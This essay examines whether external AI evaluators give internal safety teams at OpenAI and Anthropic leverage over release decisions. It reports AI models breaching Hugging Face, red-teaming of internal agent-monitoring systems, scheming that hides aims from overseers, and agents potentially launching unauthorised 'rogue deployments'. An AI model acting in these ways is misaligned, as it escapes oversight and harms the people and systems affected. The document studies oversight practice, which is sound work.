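# External evaluators as leverage for internal safety teams at AI labs

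## How AI companies decide to release a model, and where outside testers come in

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. They want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computer networks, or speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. Employees run most of these tests. Those who assess or reduce the risks of the company's models make up its internal safety team, which reports its findings and proposes safeguards. A few executives then decide whether to release the model.

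External evaluators are people or organisations outside an AI company that test its models or check its safety work in some other way. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has let outsiders try early versions of its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The best known external evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that studies how much AI models can do on their own. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access in the spring to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apollo Research, which started in London, specialises in scheming, where a model pursues its own aims and hides them from the people overseeing it. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models for severe risks. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),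 part of the Commerce Department's standards agency.

### The decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the rules for measuring severe risks and deciding what safeguards a model needs. Version 2 dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was drafting a replacement. In September, OpenAI still used the existing thresholds to classify a new model, Astra.

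OpenAI staff test each model in the areas the company tracks, which the news site The Decoder lists as biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the High threshold in any area, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The Preparedness team long did much of this testing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but the company disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

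The testers put their results into a capabilities report. For a model at High or above, staff also write a safeguards report presenting the evidence that the protections work. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Top management appoints its members. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or conclude that the safeguards fall short and propose better ones. It cannot block a release, because the CEO, or someone the CEO designates, accepts or rejects its advice and makes the final decision.

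The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the CEO. It oversees release decisions and can call for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. That power is strong on paper, but the committee depends mostly on management for information, so a tester's warning ordinarily passes through the advisory group and the CEO before a director hears of it.

The framework allows outside evidence at several points in this process but never requires it. OpenAI commits to having outsiders test a model's capabilities or attack its safeguards when it judges that a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. The Safety Advisory Group may also ask independent experts for their views on the evidence. In practice, OpenAI has used outside testers a good deal. For GPT-5, they tested long autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Some received versions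 of the model with fewer safeguards, and several could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI says that such tests supplement its own.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows that a test result can quickly change what the company must do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from 18 August 2026, cited preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It also cited a recent security incident in which OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company promised tighter security for its research environments and wider monitoring of chains of thought, which Constantin estimated would add about 20 per cent in computing overhead. Two weeks later, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model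 did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework leaves the people involved in the release decision to judge whether an outside tester's result should have the same effect as the company's own.

### The decision at Anthropic

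Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its equivalent the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect on 8 July 2026.

In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and release if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research institute GovAI. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It still commits to delay in a few scenarios that depend on what competitors do. Otherwise it must explain in a Risk Report how large the dangers from its models are and why the benefits justify them. Under the old rule, an outside finding that proved a required safeguard was missing should have been enough to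 hold a model back, but now, in most cases, the finding has to persuade someone to do so.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Each covers all of its released models and its riskier internal ones, so a release doesn't have to wait for the next report. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis, which can appear in the system card, the document on testing and safety that accompanies a new model.

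In-house experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then check it for weaknesses, and Anthropic says it will "usually" seek comments from trusted outsiders too. The report and comments go to the CEO and the responsible scaling officer, who together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The officer is in charge of carrying out the policy, which includes interpreting it, approving development and release decisions, and receiving reports that the company has broken it. This gives the safety side formal approval over the decision, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks. However, the first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders rather than mid-level safety researchers.

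After the CEO and the officer approve a Risk Report, they send it with their decisions and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic needs both bodies' approval only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

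Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has committed to outside review in some circumstances. It must get a review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. The trust can also demand a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewer. Version 3.2 introduced both powers in April 2026.

The timing weakens this duty. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewer within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the CEO and the officer have already approved the report. Anthropic says it wants to move towards having the outside review finished before the board and the trust do theirs, but the CEO and the officer would still give their approval before the outside review.

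Anthropic itself judges whether a model is "highly capable". A model qualifies if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research, which means roughly that it could replace the company's researchers or that AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it believed this model had not met the threshold. The duty to obtain a review applies to models, so it is unclear whether the filing triggers it. Outsiders may also read the evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low,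 but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Safety staff have one modest way to influence the other half of the condition, which is whether the Risk Report counts as significantly redacted. At least 200 employees read the report without redactions, and they can object that the public version omits too much. If the CEO, the officer, the board or the trust agrees, the report counts as significantly redacted. About once a year, Anthropic must also hire a third party to check whether it followed its own procedures, but this review does not assess the substance of its decisions.

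### What outsiders actually do

Companies have recently promised more outside scrutiny. Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes. That can mean quite different things:

- A pre-deployment test examines a model before its public release. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 without pay, with ten business days of access to the model, though it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee.
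- In a methodology review, outsiders check how the company ran its own tests without repeating them. Before OpenAI released the downloadable gpt-oss models, it deliberately trained them towards dangerous uses to see how bad they could get, and OpenAI says that outside reviewers' comments led it to change that procedure.
- In a review of a risk report, outsiders judge whether the company's argument holds up. METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion that its models posed very little risk from automated research, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had, among other things, counted one missing survey answer as a "no".
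- In an incident investigation, outsiders work out what went wrong after a model has caused harm or escaped its controls. The Hugging Face breach is the kind of event that would call for one.
- An embedded assessor has continuing access to some of a company's internal models, tools and staff, which Anthropic began to give a METR team in October 2026.

These forms differ greatly in how much they let outsiders affect a release. Results from a pre-deployment test can reach executives while they are still deciding. So can a methodology review, but its reviewers depend on the company's own experiments. A review of a risk report may arrive months late. METR published its criticism of the February report in May, when Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered, was already on the market. An embedded assessor could in principle raise a problem long before anyone drafts a release plan.

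Companies commonly keep the right to check, redact or approve what an evaluator publishes. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but made no redactions. It redacted more of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Such redactions limit what the public learns but not necessarily what executives read, so an outside finding could influence people inside a company even if it is never published.

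### The claim, and what would count as leverage

At both companies, safety staff can document a danger and argue for a delay, but a handful of senior people decide. The claim examined here is that outside testing strengthens the staff's case, because leaders find it harder to dismiss an independent result than a warning from their own employees. If so, safety staff have a reason to press for outside tests even when they already know roughly what the tests will find. An internal champion is an employee who presses for these tests or pushes the company to act on the results.

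Leverage here means a change in leaders' decisions that safety staff could not have obtained with their own evidence alone. For example, a CEO might refuse safety staff's request for a month's delay, then agree to it after an external evaluator reports the same problem. It also counts as leverage if the evaluator finds something the staff missed and leaders add a safeguard because of it. Correcting a survey table or improving a test procedure counts only if it changes a decision about the model.

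The definition also rules out some impressive-looking cases. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A worried safety team might want such a pause. But to credit external evaluators with it, one would need to know what Anthropic's own staff had already told Amodei, and whether that alone would have persuaded him.

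## Why an outside finding might carry more weight than an internal warning

A warning from an external evaluator might change the decision of a company's leaders even if their own safety team told them the same thing a week earlier, for at least four reasons. The outsider may be more credible, ignoring an outsider may be riskier, a rule may require a response, or the outsider may know something that the team does not. Each reason depends on its own conditions, and a test can easily meet some of them and fail others.

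### Four possible reasons

Safety staff can lack credibility because they take part in the company's internal arguments. A CEO who has heard a team ask for more time before every launch may attribute its latest request to temperament or a wish for more staff. An outside evaluator with no part in those arguments can avoid that suspicion. Leaders must still believe that the evaluator is competent and reached its conclusion independently, because merely repeating the team's analysis would give them little new reason to accept it.

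Much of the writing about evaluators' credibility concerns whether users, investors and governments should believe a company's reassurances. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a growing literature which holds that evidence about a model is credible only if outsiders can examine it independently of the developer. A sceptical CEO has the opposite worry, that safety staff overstate the danger, and these arguments don't by themselves show that an outsider's word would settle it.

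Exposure works even on leaders who don't find the evaluator especially convincing. If they overrule an internal memo, they may only have to face the people who wrote it. If directors, other employees, a regulator or a newspaper also know about the problem, leaders have to be ready to defend their decision, especially if something later goes wrong. This works only if someone whose reaction matters to them can learn of the finding. METR's early work mostly didn't meet this condition. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that METR had evaluated models under nondisclosure agreements and had to ask the companies' permission to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators, and there are already tensions over what those evaluators may publish, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing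 Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

Leaders may also respond because a policy requires it. The policy could demand a safeguard, a written reply or a board discussion whenever an evaluator raises an alarm, whatever leaders privately think of it. It would have to specify who must respond and to what, and prevent leaders from quietly waiving it. Existing company policies are much looser. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, like OpenAI, leave outside testing to their own discretion, promising it only "as appropriate". The Illinois law SB 315 goes further by making large developers hire a third party every year, but the third party's task is to audit compliance with the law. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how companies should disclose outside results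 or act on them.

Charnock and colleagues propose a firmer procedure for embedded assessments. The company would make a named senior employee accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and the company would publish which recommendations it planned to adopt. This would probably help, but a company could adopt the same rules for warnings from its own staff. The procedure gives outside testing added value only if an outside finding triggers action that an internal warning does not.

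Finally, the outsider may know more about the problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside experts are particularly useful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a company may lack the necessary data or skills. An evaluator that works with several companies can also see which safeguards a lab's rivals have found practical, although confidentiality terms may limit what it can pass on.

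There is fairly good evidence that outsiders find things staff have missed. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this turned up several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Whether the exercise gave Anthropic's safety team leverage depends on what happened next. If engineers simply fixed the vulnerabilities, it made Anthropic safer without changing any decision its leaders had made.

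### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how much an evaluator's alarm should change the beliefs of a leader who weighs evidence sensibly, and why the source of the evaluator's data matters.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models awaiting release are seriously dangerous. The safety team warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 40% of the safe ones. A team can be good at its job and still raise this many false alarms, because people who badly want to avoid missing a danger will flag many models that turn out to be safe. But 360 of the team's 450 warnings concern safe models, so a warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 20%.

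The company then brings in an outside evaluator to examine the models the team has flagged. An independent evaluator uses its own tests and makes its own mistakes. It flags 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. An evaluator that relies on the team's data also flags 80% of the dangerous models, but it repeats many of the team's false alarms and flags 50% of the safe ones.

| What leaders have heard | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of serious danger |
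|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| The team warns | 90 | 360 | 20% |
| The team warns and an independent evaluator raises an alarm | 72 | 36 | 67% |
| The team warns and an evaluator using its data raises an alarm | 72 | 180 | 29% |
| The team warns and an independent evaluator finds nothing | 18 | 324 | 5% |

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. Each alarm multiplies the odds of danger by the alarm rate in dangerous cases divided by the alarm rate in safe ones. The team's warning multiplies the odds by 90/40, or 2.25, raising them from 1:9 to 1:4. The independent evaluator's alarm then multiplies them by 8, raising them to 2:1. If the evaluator relies on the team's data, its alarm multiplies them by only 1.6.

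Whether an outside finding gives the safety team leverage depends on how much danger leaders will tolerate. If they delay a release only when danger is more likely than not, they will release despite the team's warning but delay after an independent alarm. An outside alarm based on the team's own data won't change their decision. If they would delay at a 15% chance of danger, the team's warning is already enough, and an outside test could change the decision only by reassuring them enough to release.

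Staff who ask for a test to win an argument also risk weakening their case. In this example, the independent evaluator finds nothing in 342 of the 450 cases where the team has warned, or about three-quarters of them. It is right about 324 of those models, which are safe. The other 18, about 5%, are dangerous models that the team caught and the evaluator missed, and leaders would now think each of them safer than before anyone had warned about it. If the danger is a global catastrophe, a 5% chance should still stop a release, but a CEO with a clean report may disagree.

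By the same calculation, a second team inside the company would have the same effect as an outside evaluator if its mistakes were independent of the first team's, it raised few false alarms and the leaders trusted it. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that sufficiently independent internal assessors can do some of this work. Hiring an outsider is one way to get an independent measurement, but it doesn't always succeed.

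The Forum distinguishes assessments that check the company's own tests from those in which outsiders apply their own methods, and says that agreement between different methods strengthens confidence. Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much assurance they give. At the lower levels, which include the best current practice, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, as METR did with Claude Mythos 5.1. Reviewers who work this way can still improve the company's tests, as OpenAI says they did for gpt-oss, but their agreement with the safety team is closer to the 29% case than the 67% case.

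### What responsible-AI staff reported

Technology firms had a version of this problem before they had teams working on catastrophic risk. Their responsible-AI staff tried to stop products from discriminating against people or otherwise harming them. The staff could raise concerns, but product managers and executives usually decided what to launch. Two interview studies describe how the staff tried to influence those decisions.

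Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen of them worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Interviewees most often said that their organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as disastrous press coverage or legal requirements. Some had learned to use this pressure by asking in decision-making meetings what would happen if ProPublica, the American investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. They reported that reputational risk helped them get more investment in their work.

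This is some of the most direct evidence for exposure, and it shows that staff can benefit from outside scrutiny before any outsider has found anything. It also weakens the case for commissioning a test, because staff got that benefit from an imaginary journalist. Internal evidence sometimes worked too. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models headed for deployment, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team.

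Rakova and colleagues then presented early findings at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed how a fictional AI company could change. Several groups thought internal and external pressure work best together, because employees have more information and outsiders can push harder without fearing for their jobs. Rakova and colleagues also cite older research on corporate privacy by Bamberger and Mulligan, who found that broad and ambiguous outside demands made companies rely on their privacy professionals' judgement, which gave those professionals more power. Safety staff would hope for a similar effect, although the pressure in that research came from law and public debate rather than from tests.

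Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. Coworkers were mostly friendly to the ethics workers but often didn't carry out their recommendations. Companies put launch dates first and rewarded what they could measure, and ethics staff had trouble putting numbers on harm. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships they relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months.

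The same intern said that to win an argument, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence that strong. An outsider might supply better evidence, but it would have to meet the same standard if leaders applied that standard to everyone.

Speaking up was also risky. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have no protection if he reported it. An outside finding could spread that risk, since an employee could point to someone else's report. Many interviewees wanted something more formal, such as compulsory early reviews and the authority to demand changes before a launch. A few already had compulsory impact assessments, which sent sensitive products to a committee for approval, and most of those people liked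 them.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) places studies like these in a larger body of research, much of which finds that product teams and ethics teams have conflicting incentives. The pattern is plausible, but neither study tested outside evaluation at a frontier AI company. Neither drew a random sample, many of the people Ali and colleagues approached declined to talk, and those who agreed were describing their own disputes. They mostly dealt with fairness rather than catastrophe. Safety staff at OpenAI and Anthropic also have formal routes to the CEO that most of these people lacked.

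### Beth Barnes on auditors and insiders

Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding METR, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in early 2025 that safety-minded people tend to overrate both how well their companies treat outsiders and how much they themselves can achieve inside.

Barnes complained that safety-minded employees assume their company must support outside testing because it cares about safety, so any obstacle must lie elsewhere. By her account, Nick Joseph of Anthropic had blamed a shortage of technically competent evaluators. Barnes disagreed. She said METR had the skills and had suggested arrangements that would demand less of METR, such as reviewing tests that the company ran itself or placing an evaluator on the company's testing team. She said companies tended to want a promise that METR would run a test on every model, so that they could say someone had.

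Barnes would not describe anything METR had done up to then as "meaningful oversight". She wanted the results to reach decision-makers, and she wanted METR to be free to say when the company had declined one of its recommendations. She also wanted employees to see what the company had told METR so that they could check it. Only the last of these has much to do with whether a finding is correct. The other two would make it harder to ignore, which suggests that Barnes did not expect METR's independence to be enough by itself.

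She thought the companies were doing more than she would expect from purely selfish firms, and that the main demand on them was probably for senior people's attention. METR hadn't pushed very hard, and had mostly been "vaguely showing up and asking nicely". Some of her complaints are now out of date. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, worked inside OpenAI's offices in the summer of 2026 to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators access similar to an employee's.

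Barnes was harsher about joining an AI company to make its culture more cautious. She thought the record of this approach "looks pretty bad", since many people had tried it, given up and left. She still saw three good reasons to work inside. Some people are unusually good at company politics. Others can put safety measures into the products, and can at least run the tests themselves if the company won't cooperate with outsiders. And some are prepared to blow the whistle, which matters because outside oversight partly depends on the company not lying about what it is doing.

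Barnes said that influence from outside has a much better record, but she didn't give a count of successes on either side. She knows the companies well, but she also runs an evaluator that competes with them for staff. People who left the companies may also have achieved something before they went. Even if she is right, her comparison doesn't show that outside testing strengthens the people who stay. Leaders who ignore their own staff might ignore METR as well.

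Her point about whistleblowers is more relevant to the claim. An evaluator usually can't tell whether a company has left out something important, but an employee who works on the system often can. Evaluators therefore need employees at least as much as employees need them, and a test will probably give safety staff more leverage if they can check what the company told the evaluators.

### Would leaders dismiss the outsider?

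Executives can easily dismiss an unwelcome report by saying that its writers don't understand the company's systems. Barnes said that companies sometimes like to give the impression that everyone outside is clueless, but that in her experience they were often wrong. She said METR was as good as the companies, or slightly better, at elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. She cited a benchmark that asks models to make machine-learning code run faster. Published results suggested that models could speed up the code by only a few per cent, but after one METR researcher spent four weeks improving the elicitation, the models could roughly double the code's speed.

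Still, outsiders often know less than internal staff, usually because of the terms on which they work. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent six days at OpenAI. According to Charnock and colleagues, they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A leader who wanted to discount their conclusions could have cited these limits.

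There is also some evidence that companies routinely ignore outside advice. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80% said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure sounds worse than it is, since it includes auditors who had only one recommendation turned down. But it is enough to reject the idea that leaders will act on a finding simply because it comes from outside.

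Direct access to the models and internal systems would answer part of the objection, because evaluators could run their own tests and become better informed without becoming less independent. If they saw only the safety team's write-ups, they would learn more about the company but also take on the team's mistakes. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. That is the right standard, but evaluators would still depend on the company to grant the access.

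When an executive dismisses an outside finding by saying that the evaluator misunderstood the company's safeguards, a member of the safety team can explain whether that is true. If the employee supports the finding, it becomes harder to dismiss, because leaders can't easily accuse the evaluator of always wanting a delay or the employee of not knowing the system. This only works if the two reached their views separately. If the safety team helped write the evaluator's conclusions, leaders have good reason to treat them as one opinion.

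### Could outside testing replace the safety team?

A company that can buy tests from outsiders might decide that it needs fewer safety staff of its own. A Frontier Model Forum report says that outside assessments complement internal work and do not replace it, but it also lists as a benefit that developers can get specialised expertise "without maintaining large standing teams" for every possible risk. This is sensible in narrow fields. Few companies need permanent experts on every class of pathogen, and hiring some for a month may produce a better test. The danger is that managers will apply the same reasoning to the people who know the company's own models.

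The invented example gives a rough idea of the loss. If the company had no safety team and simply sent every model to the independent evaluator, an alarm would raise the chance of danger from 10% to 47%. With the team's earlier warning, it reached 67%. A leader who delays only above 50% would therefore delay the release if the team had warned first, but go ahead without that warning, even though the outside finding was the same.

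A company could also weaken its safety team while keeping it. Leaders who get used to having an outside result before each release may treat every internal warning as provisional until the evaluator confirms it. That would be particularly damaging for problems that no outsider has the access or time to examine, because leaders would have only the safety team's judgment to rely on.

Outside assessments still require capable employees. Charnock and colleagues expect the assessments to take up staff time and possibly displace other work, and suggest that companies appoint people to coordinate them. If a company cut its safety team because it had hired evaluators, fewer employees could explain a finding to the leaders or notice that managers had given the evaluators the wrong information.

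## Getting an outside test commissioned from inside the company

Somebody at the company has to arrange an outside test before its findings can influence anyone. That means getting approval, agreeing a contract and keeping an unreleased model running securely for the evaluators. The test won't happen if nobody finds time for this work, so an unenthusiastic executive can prevent it without refusing.

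In the first half of 2023, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release, but it seems to have had no special access to new models for some time afterwards. In 2024, only one recent case was public of a leading company giving early access to an evaluator specialising in dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind had given the UK government's institute limited access to a model. An Anthropic employee argued that the world lacked respected outside organisations that could do the job. METR admitted it was short-staffed and couldn't promise every company thorough tests at short notice. But it said the companies' willingness to share access was the bigger obstacle, and that it would expect to take the blame publicly if a test fell through because METR was too busy.

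Someone who worked on an early collaboration between METR and Anthropic recalled struggling to keep a model available while Anthropic was rebuilding the systems it ran on. Both organisations also kept changing their contact people. The same person said that once the set-up existed, giving an evaluator access was as easy as clicking a button. An internal champion's first task may therefore be the routine work of getting that set-up built. They then have to stay in the job long enough for the evaluator to have a consistent contact.

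### Employees who pressed for outside scrutiny

Few employees have described publicly how they got a test approved. The clearest case is from March 2026, when METR tested Anthropic's monitoring systems for weaknesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) credits an Anthropic staff member with starting that collaboration, but doesn't say whether any executive needed persuading.

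*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives a fuller account of a different campaign. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's current RSP, writes that he joined the company full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and began pushing for an overhaul the next month. The new version, published a year later, moved towards outside review, a change he says he is excited about. But he doesn't describe a fight over the review provisions, and most of what he writes about them explains why they aren't stricter.

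At OpenAI, arranging outside tests is part of someone's job. The speaker's biography for *Red Teaming AI Systems* (Ahmad, 2024) lists Lama Ahmad as leading the company's work on third-party assessment and auditing, as well as its red teaming, in which people attack a model to expose its weaknesses. The biography doesn't show whether Ahmad had to argue for any particular test. The abstract of *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for bringing in outsiders, but persuading OpenAI's own leaders isn't one of them. Outsiders can discover new risks, find gaps in safeguards, help create better measurements, and increase public trust in the company's assessments.

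No employee in these accounts says they wanted an outside test because leaders would dismiss the safety team's own results. This is only weak evidence that the motive was absent, because staff would be unlikely to mention it in a company publication. There is good evidence that some safety staff want outside scrutiny and work to get it, but the claim that they want it as leverage is still an inference.

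### Writing review into the company's policy

A written rule saves staff from having to win the same argument for every model, but it is slow to obtain. Karnofsky spent a year on the new RSP, even though he advised the responsible scaling officer and teams across the company brought him questions about what the policy required of them. A junior researcher with the same idea would probably have needed longer or given up.

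Karnofsky also explains why Anthropic required outside review only at a very high level of capability. A reviewer sees highly sensitive information and can then comment on it publicly. If the reviewer's opinion is unreasonable, Anthropic has little recourse, because it chose the reviewer and can't easily argue in public about private details. The company also had almost no experience with such reviews, and it might have committed to one and then found no suitable reviewer. Karnofsky hoped that a distant requirement would push Anthropic to practise now and signal to potential reviewers that demand was coming. He concedes that the threshold should ideally be lower, and says it was set so high partly because the drafters were short of time.

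This is a candid account of the fear that a champion of outside testing has to overcome. The fear is reasonable, and it comes from people believing the reviewer, which is also what could give safety staff leverage.

Karnofsky's best evidence that a written commitment can change what a company does concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The old RSP committed Anthropic to strong protection against jailbreaks that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Many departments with other priorities had to help. Engineers had to build the filters into the product and keep them cheap to run, while others dealt with complaints from customers whose harmless requests had been blocked. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like the RSP. He thinks most of the pressure came from everyone knowing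 that leaders had publicly backed the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. He is judging his own project, but his explanation is plausible and should also apply to a promised outside review.

The obvious weakness is that the company can rewrite its policy. A critic who replied to Karnofsky's post recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had described the earlier RSP as binding, before the company dropped its general commitment to pause. Whatever the merits of the change, employees who had relied on that commitment in an internal argument could no longer do so.

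A company may also be tempted to decide that a rule doesn't yet apply. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure under the old policy to conclude that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding them could have forced a pause. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but GovAI lists this incentive among the company's reasons for changing the policy. A compulsory review is much less disruptive than a pause, so the temptation should be weaker, but it will remain as long as Anthropic decides for itself whether its models have reached the threshold.

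The Long-Term Benefit Trust is another possible ally, since it can demand a review and Anthropic must brief it regularly. An employee who can't persuade the CEO to commission an outside test might hope the trust will ask for one, but the trust would first have to hear about the concern, and its briefings come from the company.

### Starting with a pilot

Leaders commit to much less with a pilot, since they can agree to one review without promising a second. In 2025 Anthropic let METR review a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model's own actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The pilot covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and only one of the four kinds of threat that Anthropic's later Risk Reports cover.

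The pilot led to more reviews. METR reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March (METR, 2026) and lists three further reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by early November. Five published reviews in just over a year is good evidence that a pilot can become a regular practice. The monitoring exercise also spread to OpenAI. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

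To get a pilot going, a champion needs a narrow question, a team willing to give up some time, and an evaluator that the lawyers can accept. Afterwards, the most useful thing the champion can report may be that no secrets leaked and the evaluator was fair, because executives then have less reason to fear the next review. A pilot that goes well directly addresses Karnofsky's worry about inexperience and may ease his worry about unreasonable reviewers.

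Leaders can use a pilot review to put off a real commitment. They can choose the area where they expect the fewest problems, mention the outside review in public, and then drop the idea when the employee who organised it moves to another team. That employee can guard against this by agreeing with leaders beforehand what would count as success and when the next review would happen. Leaders could still back out, but they would at least have to give a reason for stopping.

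### How METR arranged the Frontier Risk Report

In its largest pilot, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR evaluated each company as a whole rather than a single model, and designed the assessment to be repeated regularly, independent of product launches.

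The companies already knew METR. METR (2025) wrote in its November progress report that it was still helping AI companies develop their safety policies. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), says it advised on structuring and launching the pilot and on negotiating the agreements.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how employees used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public details could appear in the public report. The public report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy.

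METR is "especially grateful" to staff at each company for their work on a process that had no template. This is the best evidence of what employees contributed, and it concerns practical work done after the companies had shown interest. METR does not thank them for persuading management to take part. It would be surprising if four competitors had given the same outsider access to their internal models without anyone inside arguing for it, but METR's account doesn't establish who did, or whether METR's own approach to senior people was enough.

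Under the agreements, a company could leave without the public knowing at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. This probably made the test easier to pitch, because an internal champion could tell a nervous executive that the company could withdraw quietly. It also took away the champion's best argument for staying, since nobody outside would have noticed a departure. Four companies stayed to the end, and outsiders can't tell whether a fifth started and left. METR says it chose this term partly because it needs good working relationships with companies.

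Inviting several companies at once may also have helped, because a leader risks less if rivals are exposed too. METR tried not to encourage comparisons between the companies. It concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and it now lists Amazon among the companies that have piloted its risk assessments.

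### Using an incident

After a serious incident, an employee pushing for an outside test no longer has to convince anyone that the danger is real. Executives also need an explanation that people will believe, and the company is badly placed to provide one itself. In July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face breach, METR published a list of questions that outside investigators should answer. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. It said a full investigation could take weeks or months.

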